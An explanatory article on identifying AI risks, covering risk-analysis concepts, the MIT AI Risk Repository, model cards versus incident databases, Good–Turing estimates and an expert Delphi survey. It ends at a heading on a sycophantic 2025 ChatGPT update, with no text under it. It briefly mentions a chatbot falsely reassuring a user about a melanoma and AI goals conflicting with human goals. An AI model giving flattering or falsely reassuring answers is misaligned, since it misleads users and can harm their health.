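# Identifying the risks of AI: why it is hard, and how risk management methods have been adapted to it

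## What it means to identify a risk, and what makes AI different

Risk identification is the stage of risk management at which people work out what could go wrong, before they estimate how likely or how serious it would be. Engineers refined the methods for it in nuclear power, aerospace and the chemical industry. Developers, regulators and researchers now borrow those methods for artificial intelligence, above all for general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier AI. How well the methods fit AI is an open question, and much of the difficulty arises at the identification stage.

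OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program, in November 2022. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) cites a count of a million users within five days. Suppose a user has a melanoma, describes it to ChatGPT as a dark mole, and asks whether to see a doctor. ChatGPT answers that the mole sounds harmless, and the user stays at home.

A risk manager would break this story into parts. Language models' tendency to produce fluent but false statements is a *hazard*, meaning a property, condition or state that can cause harm if something activates it. A hazard is one kind of *risk source*, which is anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination. The absence of a doctor from the conversation is also a risk source, although, unlike high voltage, it has no harmful property of its own. The false reassurance is an *event*, and the late diagnosis is its *consequence*.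 The whole chain from risk source to harm is a *scenario*. Its *likelihood* is the probability that it happens, and its *severity* is how bad the outcome would be. The *risk* is the possible harm, described by its scenario, likelihood and severity.

Most of this vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose general standard ISO 31000 also sets out the usual order of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reduces that order to five steps. In planning, managers decide what the exercise covers and how much risk is acceptable. In identification, they list the risks, and in analysis, they estimate each risk's likelihood and severity. In evaluation, they compare those estimates with the criteria set during planning, and in mitigation, they reduce any risk that doesn't meet the criteria until it does.

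Every later step of risk management works from the list of identified risks. Suppose the list for a chatbot includes the risk that it misses a melanoma, but not the risk that a user who talks to it every night for company grows steadily more isolated. Nobody will then test for isolation, estimate its likelihood and severity, compare it with the risk criteria, or build a safeguard against it. An omission is also harder to challenge than a bad estimate, which colleagues can see and dispute. Standards call for monitoring and review throughout, which may reveal the omission, but by then the product may have millions of users.

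### Risk as a set of scenarios

The clearest account of what such a list is for dates from 1981. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

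R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They define the hazard as the set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), leaving out the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk from it. They treat risk as relative to the observer. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox would say it is perfectly safe to reach in for the post. On this view, identifying risks is more than preparation for calculating them, because the risk depends partly on what the analyst knows.

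Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give the same score to a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of harm. It is made by ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst one backwards. Since analysts are also unsure of the frequencies themselves, Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition uses a family of curves to show this uncertainty.

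An omission affects either kind of result. For example, a hypothetical company lists three ways its chatbot could seriously harm people over a year.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Number of victims | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Fraud with text from the chatbot | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Failure of a service that relies on the chatbot | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 |
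| Total | | | 2.4 |

The expected harm is 2.4 victims a year. Suppose the company then refines its estimates until it is confident that each probability is right to within 10 percent. The total now lies between 2.16 and 2.64. But the list leaves out users who come to depend on the chatbot for company, a scenario with a probability of 0.01 and 1,000 victims. Including it adds 10 to the total, so the true figure is 12.4, far outside the company's range. More work on the three listed probabilities would have narrowed that range without correcting the omission.

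The error in the curve is less obvious. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, the chance of any serious harm in the year is 0.35 without the missing scenario and 0.36 with it, so most of the curve is nearly right. But the curve is missing its tail, so the company believes its worst case is 10 victims when it is 1,000.

Kaplan and Garrick knew the objection from the dispute over the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants. In their paraphrase, the critic says that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, and will never trust even a careful analysis because it may omit scenarios nobody thought of. This is the *completeness problem*: no method can show that a list of scenarios leaves out nothing important. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that no method can show this, but they rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors,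 because every alternative to a reactor also needs a risk analysis, which has the same gap.

Their remedy was to add one more category, s with the index N+1, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the list logically complete, though they admitted that it looks like a trick at first glance. They argued that it turns "what about the things you have not thought of?" into a question about a probability, which evidence can help answer. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that scenarios of this kind have not happened yet. If they had, they would be on the list under their own names. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then shows how much this evidence should change the probability.

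In a simple version of the calculation, unlisted scenarios occur independently of one another with yearly frequency φ, so the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). If every value of φ is equally plausible at the start and none of these scenarios occurs in T years, Bayes' theorem gives an average estimate of 1/T for φ, with 95 per cent confidence that φ is below about 3/T. The average estimate is therefore one in a thousand per year after a thousand years of operation, added up over many similar plants, and one in four per year after four years of operating a chatbot.

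So the "other" category works well where there is a long record of similar machines, but AI's record is shorter and the systems in it are less alike. If the company replaces the underlying model every few months, it is unclear how much of the old record still counts. With only three uneventful months of data, the same calculation gives an average of four unlisted events a year, which is not a useful estimate. The argument also assumes that people would have noticed any unlisted events. A reactor accident is hard to miss, but loneliness among users might rise slowly for years without anyone connecting it to the product. The absence of events is evidence of how often unlisted scenarios occur, but it is very little evidence of the third member of the triplet, how much damage one would do, which is what mattered in the example above. Nor can anyone design a safeguard against scenarios that nobody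 has thought of.

The problem also persists in the nuclear sector. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that the Finnish nuclear regulator found that the scenario methods for a planned waste repository at Olkiluoto might lack "comprehensiveness", even though an underground repository has only one purpose.

### Why the list is harder to write for general-purpose AI

Classical methods work despite incomplete lists because their users can identify most ways of failing in advance. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty with frontier AI to its developers' inability to specify and bound its failure modes the way nuclear and aerospace engineers can with theirs.

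One reason is that a language model's abilities are open-ended. Zanotti and colleagues discuss an AI system that detects skin cancer from images. Even if it is more accurate than a doctor, a misdiagnosis can kill a patient. But its only job is to tell cancerous tissue from benign, so an analyst can quickly work through the ways it could get that wrong. ChatGPT can make the same mistake, but people also use language models for financial analysis, programming and teaching, and to write malicious software or disinformation. The developers may not have had any of these uses in mind when they trained the model. Even tests meant to find the limits of a model's abilities may not find them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, and could not establish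 one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, so the result doesn't prove that its skill is unlimited, but it gives an analyst less evidence of what the model cannot do than the number of tasks suggests.

The abilities also change quickly. METR measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from the same update that recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they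 still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. At that doubling rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so even a careful list of risks written last December for the best model then available concerns a system that could handle tasks perhaps a tenth as long as today's best model can.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs,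 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For someone who keeps a risk list, the doubling time matters most because it affects how soon the list goes out of date.

Much of the harm depends on who uses the system and where. Zanotti and colleagues use a scheme from the study of natural disasters that splits risk into hazard, exposure (who or what could come to harm) and vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). A volcano is a hazard, but it poses no risk if nobody lives near it. A system that recommends videos is a mild hazard, but it reaches nearly everyone on a platform. A social robot in a care home reaches only a handful of people, but they may be unusually easy to deceive or upset. With a chatbot, all of this varies from one conversation to the next. If it wrongly says that a mole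 is harmless, a dermatologist would recognise the error and come to no harm, but the same sentence may shorten another user's life by years.

A model's ability, like the harm it can do, depends on the setting. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. It would be rash to generalise to other workplaces from one employer's tasks and standard. But a score on a general index is evidently not enough to establish how well a model will do a particular job, and a model that falls short of the job while its users trust the score is itself a risk source.

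Zanotti and colleagues favour, in principle, releasing a new system to a few people first and watching what happens. But they point out that some risks appear only when a great many people use a system, so a small trial will miss them. A larger trial would catch more of these risks but would also expose more people to them.

### Tests, incidents and expert judgement

People need grounds for listing something as a risk, and for AI these come mainly from model tests, records of past incidents and expert judgement.

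Frontier developers identify risks mainly by testing their models. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards, and test whether a model has reached them. These tests measure what a model can do, but a risk also depends on who uses that ability, who could be harmed, and what defences are in place. Ziosi and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and are less systematic about the setting of use and about affordances, meaning what the tools and access around a model allow it to do. Differences in setting and affordances can also lead tests to underestimate a model's abilities. Evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its later users will, and so conclude that it lacks an ability that appears a month after release.

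An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Incidents are better evidence in one respect, because they involve real users in real settings. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Many collections rely on voluntary reports, however, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that such reports may reflect public attention more than probability or severity. The user with the melanoma may never connect the late diagnosis with a conversation two years earlier, and so may never report it. Databases also cannot record a type of incident before it first happens. Regulators therefore face the evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting while the public stays exposed.

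When other evidence runs out, analysts tend to rely on judgement. METR did this with Claude Mythos 5. Its tasks had set no upper bound on the model's abilities, so it inferred from the general trend, and from some additional information that Anthropic supplied, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks. That inference seems reasonable but remains uncertain. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, meaning that the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten.

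On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Cotra also acknowledged that the new estimate was very noisy, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This forecast concerned a single well-defined quantity with six years of measurements behind it, whereas an expert estimating the yearly probability of an AI-assisted biological attack has no such series to extend.

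## The MIT AI Risk Repository and the record of real incidents

No expert thinks of every risk, so it helps to combine the lists that many people have published. The largest such collection is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland opened in August 2024. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (documents that sort the risks of AI into categories).

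The repository was needed partly because writers on AI use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Risk Repository*. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal data from its training text, or to a government using AI to watch its citizens. Anyone comparing two lists of risks therefore has to read both closely to find out whether they overlap.

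### How the team built the repository

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint archives for papers that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". This search, along with citations and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Because that was too many to read, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to accept or reject a paper and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once they had found 50 irrelevant papers in a row and some other conditions were met, which left 9,343 records unread.

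The reviewers knew of four papers that the search should find. The program had found three of them but placed the fourth several thousand places further down the queue. When the reviewers switched to a different learning model, the fourth paper appeared within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43 frameworks. The database search, though careful and systematic, found only 21 of these, fewer than half. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the remaining nine. So the completeness problem arises even in the search for other people's lists.

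Since then anyone has been able to suggest a document through a public form, and the team reviews the suggestions twice a year. Between May 2024 and December 2025 they considered 122 and accepted 31. To qualify, a document must be in English, propose its own classification, and cover more than one type of AI risk across several places and industries.

Five researchers copied the risks from each document word for word. A "risk" in the repository is therefore an entry from one of these documents, such as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Such an entry is much coarser than a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and the same worry may appear dozens of times in different wording. The total of 1,725 reflects how much people have written, and the number of distinct things that could go wrong may be far smaller or far larger.

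The team then sorted the entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy, adapted from one the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016, classifies each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and when it happens.

| Factor | Category | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A human decision or action | 38% |
| | An AI system's decision or action | 42% |
| | Other or unclear | 20% |
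| Intent | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional: an unexpected outcome | 35% |
| | Unspecified | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% |
| | Both or unspecified | 25% |

When criminals use a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, the cause is human, intentional and post-deployment. This is the most common combination, accounting for 18 per cent of all risks. The false reassurance about a melanoma falls under the next most common, an AI system that causes harm unintentionally after deployment, at 14 per cent. These categories simplify the events they describe. The patient with the melanoma also decided to trust the chatbot, and Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from interactions between people and AI, which a choice between "human" and "AI" obscures.

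The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by the kind of hazard or harm. The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of six areas of language-model risk, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They tried to fit every entry into it, changed the categories to account for what was left over, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. The entries left over were mostly about malfunctions of the AI system, security weaknesses, and races between developers that move faster than regulation. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

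| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
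| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals in conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The source frameworks cover these domains unevenly. More than three quarters deal with AI system safety, and more than three quarters deal with socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7 per cent mention multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems compete, collude or pass on each other's errors. Just two of the 74 mention AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

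The best argument for the repository is that a company using one typical framework as its checklist starts with only a third of the repository's 24 subdomains. The hypothetical company in the previous section overlooked users who come to depend on its chatbot for companionship. The repository's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, so an employee who went through all the subdomains would have come across the missing risk. They would still have had to work out how the dependence arises, how likely it is and how many people it would affect. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, and nothing on how one risk might set off another.

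### Whether the categories are complete

The first version of the repository had 777 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains. The team added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025. The number of risks more than doubled, but the team needed only one new subdomain, for multi-agent risks.

An optimist would conclude that the categories are nearly complete, because if new frameworks keep describing the same risks, there are probably few left to find. The later frameworks also looked in some new places. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025), that batch included one on robots and other AI with a physical body, and one on AI systems that carry out scientific research. Two others started from real incidents. One team sorted 499 publicly reported incidents, and researchers at MITRE, an American research organisation,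 worked from 135 incidents with chatbots. A classification that starts from incidents depends less on what earlier theorists happened to think of, so these two had a fair chance of exposing a large gap in the scheme, but neither led to a new subdomain.

But the method makes new categories rare, because the team creates one only when an entry fits nowhere else, and some existing categories are very broad. For example, "dangerous capabilities" and "lack of capability or robustness" together cover nearly anything an AI system does too well or too badly. A single researcher assigns each entry to the category that fits best. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would sort the entries the same way.

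When a set of categories has no place for some type of risk, those risks can end up in a neighbouring category and make it look more common than it is. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort several thousand risks that developers had described, once into MIT's seven domains and once into DeepMind's categories, which have no place for ordinary malfunctions. With DeepMind's categories, the malfunctions ended up under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62 per cent of all the risks, while the nearest MIT domain had 44 per cent. MIT's human coders did notice this gap, but they had hundreds of risks that didn't fit to alert them. A new type of risk would probably appear as one or two odd entries, which are easier to miss.

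The 74 frameworks are also not independent of one another. Many of their authors have read each other's work, and the DeepMind taxonomy from which the MIT team started is among the most cited works in the collection. Risto Uuk, an author of the repository, is also the lead author of one of the 74, a taxonomy of systemic risks. People who wrote existing frameworks recommend further ones for inclusion. All but five of the documents appeared after 2020, and most concentrate on language models. People often first describe a new danger in a paper about that danger alone. The repository excludes such papers, so the danger enters it only after somebody includes it in a broader framework.

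Both readings are probably right about different things. The 24 subdomains may well be close to a complete list of the categories of AI risk that English-speaking researchers now discuss. But a list of categories is easy to complete if the categories are wide enough, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category was. A risk manager needs the scenarios within each category, and the slow growth in the number of categories is hardly evidence of how many of those scenarios have been identified.

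### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

A list of risks can have all the right headings and still direct most of its readers' attention to the wrong ones. To examine this, Rao and colleagues compared the repository with what developers write about their own models and with real incidents.

The developers' views came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Some models there have a *model card*, a page where the developer describes the model and its limits. In July 2024 the site held 765,973 models. Of these, 461,181 had a card, and 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks. About 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining 9,668 cards, about one in fifty of all the cards on the site, mentioned risks 37,401 times. Most of these mentions were copies, and Rao and colleagues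 removed them to get 2,863 distinct risks. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find that developers adopt model cards unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems.

For researchers' views, Rao and colleagues used the repository's original 43 frameworks, in which they counted 967 risks. The third source was the AI Incident Database, to which contributors submit reports, mostly from the news. Volunteer editors review the reports and group those about the same event. In January 2025 the database had 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports.

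GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven domains, while the repository's risks kept the labels that MIT's coders had given them. The model classified each item three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks from the developers' catalogue, the model agreed with human coders 84 per cent of the time, though with so few risks the true figure could be anywhere from about 71 to 92 per cent. It also matched 83 per cent of the MIT team's labels. A later review by hand found errors in under 1 per cent of the developers' catalogue, but people who start from a machine's answer may be inclined to accept it. These checks used model cards and academic lists, and the model may be more or less accurate with news stories.

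| Domain | Developers (37,401 mentions) | Researchers (967 risks) | Incidents (869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, with AI system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | about 40%, with discrimination | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
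| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mainly about what they can see while building and testing a model. They report that it handles texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) poorly, or that it has "biases toward anime female characters". This focus is reasonable, since bias and malfunction account for about half of the incidents. In one of these, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

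The developers' lists are weakest on fraud. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of all the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Yet only 4 per cent of the developers' mentions concern misuse of any kind. When developers do mention it, the wording may be too vague to help. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". That could lead to a romance scam, a forged political speech or nothing at all, so a reader cannot tell which safeguard to build. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlook these harms because they depend on how people treat one another, which is hard to predict from a model's design.

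The case against the researchers is weaker. Misuse accounts for 17 per cent of their entries and 22 per cent of incidents, but part of this gap may come from the classifier. In the check against MIT's labels, GPT-4o classed 32 risks as misuse that the MIT coders had placed elsewhere, about three per cent of the repository, before allowing for errors in the other direction. Still, some of the researchers' misuse entries concern weapons and cyberattacks, so they give fraud less space than the 17 per cent suggests. They also give misinformation only 6 per cent of their entries, though it accounts for 13 per cent of incidents.

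A more basic problem with comparing shares is that a list of risks doesn't have to be proportional to past events. If every framework had a single clear entry on fraud, fraud would be a small fraction of the repository, but readers of any framework would still see it. So the low share for researchers may only mean that they describe fraud briefly. Brevity explains the developers' result less well, because few model cards mention misuse at all, and a person who downloads a model usually reads its card but not those of other models.

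The cards are now more than two years old, which matters because developers' habits were already changing. Between a 2022 snapshot and the July 2024 one, the share of risks about misuse grew fourfold and the share about privacy and security sixfold, while the proportion of cards with any section on risks fell from 17 to 14 per cent. The cards also predate AI systems that can work alone on tasks that take a person days. They come from a site for openly shared models, so they provide little evidence of how the companies behind the leading closed models identify risks.

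### Why incident databases mislead too

The recorded incidents are not a reliable measure of how harm is distributed, so the other two lists can't be judged against them. The AI Incident Database depends on what journalists publish and what volunteers submit. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases automatically from news articles, which makes it less dependent on volunteers but no less dependent on the press.

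A database built from press reports can make the rarer of two harms look more common. Suppose that in one year chatbots wrongly reassure 10,000 people about a serious illness, and journalists hear of one case in 5,000. In the same year criminals commit 200 deepfake frauds, and journalists hear of one in four. The database would gain two medical incidents and 50 frauds, although the medical errors were 50 times as common. Fraud victims know that a crime took place and have a reason to report it, while patients may put the harm down to bad luck. Companies know of many more failures than the public does, but where reporting is voluntary they have little reason to publish the embarrassing ones.

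Even when a harm is reported, its cause may be unclear. If a firm buys an AI system and dismisses 50 clerks six months later, the software may have replaced them, or the firm may have lost a large customer. Editors have to decide from a few press articles whether this was an AI incident. The cause is easier to identify when a robot punctures a can of bear spray, so the record probably captures sudden physical accidents more reliably than slow economic changes. The counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of AI users. A rise from 100 incidents to 200 could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that twice as many people use it, or that newspapers have assigned more reporters to it.

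These gaps limit what the comparison can show. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18 per cent of the risks researchers identified but only 4 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues attribute this difference to the researchers' foresight, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but we can't tell from the incident record, which would look much the same if the researchers had exaggerated these harms.

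The most serious limitation of an incident database is that it holds only what has already happened. Almost all the misuse incidents are fraud or large-scale disinformation, and almost none involve cyberattacks or weapons. That low count is weak evidence about attacks that would need a more capable model than the ones available when the incidents took place.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of incident

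A record of past events contains some information about what is missing from it. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to extract this information during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Their estimate uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once.

Imagine a database with N = 1,000 incidents, which its editors have sorted into types. Most types have several incidents, but n₁ = 30 incidents are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the database is

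P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

This works because each incident in the database can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. If each one is taken out in turn and compared with the other 999, only the 30 unique incidents are of a new type, which is a rate of 30 in 1,000. The real next incident should have about the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

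Each incident has a 3 per cent chance of being of a new type, so the probability that the next 100 include at least one new type is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The editors should therefore expect a new type soon, even though their database already covers 97 per cent of incoming incidents. This calculation improves on Kaplan and Garrick's because it also uses how often the known types have recurred. Like theirs, it measures only frequency, not severity, so the new type could be a trivial nuisance or the worst disaster on record.

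The estimated chance of a new type of incident also depends on how finely the editors sort. If they use only the repository's seven domains, every domain will have many incidents, no incident will be unique, and the estimate will be zero. If they count every difference in victim, place and software, all 1,000 incidents will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. Wide subdomains likewise make new kinds of risk look rare as the repository grows. The estimate is useful only if the types match the differences that matter for prevention, for example if two incidents count as the same type when the same safeguard would have stopped both.

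The harder problem is that the method assumes a fixed source. Each incident must be a random draw from a set of possibilities whose probabilities stay the same. For words in a language or butterflies in a forest, that may be near enough to the truth for some years. AI developers change the set every few months. Suppose that the 1,000 incidents all involve chatbots, and that next year half of all incidents involve a new kind of system that acts on its own. If a fifth of those are of types that nobody has seen before, the chance that an incident is of a new type becomes

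0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.5%

That is almost four times the original estimate, and no one could have learned it from the old database. The 20 per cent figure has to come from another source, such as tests of the new system or somebody's judgement.

Incidents aren't independent either. One successful deepfake fraud attracts imitators, so the database fills with near copies. The proportion of unique incidents then falls, which lowers the estimate even though the world is no more predictable. Changes in what editors accept or newspapers cover can also shift the estimate. For AI, the Good–Turing figure is best treated as a rough minimum, because it estimates how much novelty to expect if the technology, its users and its reporters all stay the same.

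### Asking experts which risks matter most

A government cannot determine from the repository or the incident record which risks to deal with first. Many of the same researchers at MIT and Queensland therefore asked a panel of experts, and published the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts see how the others answered and why, and may revise their own answers. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most forceful member. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 79 per cent of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.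 Some were invited, and others applied through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey.

Each expert rated only the subdomains they knew well, so each subdomain received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each subdomain, the expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds further safeguards specific to AI, and once for a world in which governments and companies take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

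Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
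| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores are so close together that their order means very little. When the experts assumed that pragmatic measures would be taken, they lowered their estimates for all 24 risks. Five stayed above 10 per cent: three of those in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None fell below 5 per cent. The panel judged that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility for acting.

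The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, says that 18 of the 24 domains "carry" a probability of at least 10 per cent. That wording presents an average of opinions as a property of the risks. In the paper itself, Saeri and colleagues are more careful, describing the figures as summaries of belief. They treat the 10 per cent line as a reference level with no special meaning, which some risks might cross after a small change in the definitions.

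The estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and spread over five years it would be hard to notice in global statistics. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters of the century. One expert could give environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe while thinking of the financial loss, and another could give weapons the same figure while thinking of the deaths. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. In forecasting tournaments where catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they are based on such different definitions of catastrophe.

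The choice of experts probably also pushes the numbers up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are likely to worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each rated the risks they had chosen to study. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. The researchers still preferred specialists because those forecasters may know too little about subjects such as the security of AI systems to tell one risk from another. The narrow intervals in the table show only how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, and all of those experts could be wrong in the same direction.

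Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they always happened together, it would be 10 per cent. The panel didn't estimate this combined probability, and the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

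The study does show which risks currently concern informed people and how much they expect ordinary measures to help. Their estimate of how much these measures would help is perhaps more useful than the headline result, because the same experts rated both scenarios, and a tendency to exaggerate would affect both. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. Some analysts use expert probabilities like these as inputs for more detailed risk models, where such differences in interpretation are harder to spot.

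The panel's ratings can also correct the incident record. Cyberattacks and weapons hardly appear among the 869 incidents, yet the experts rated them near the top, and for harms that have not yet occurred, the experts' reasoning is better evidence than a lack of recorded incidents. The ratings may be less reliable for slow and private harms. Overreliance came 20th in severity, but it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may fail to capture some of what people care about, or that people notice different risks outside their own field. The panel could also rank only the 24 subdomains it was given, so it could not have rated a danger that all 74 frameworks had missed.

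## OpenAI's list of tracked risks and the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025

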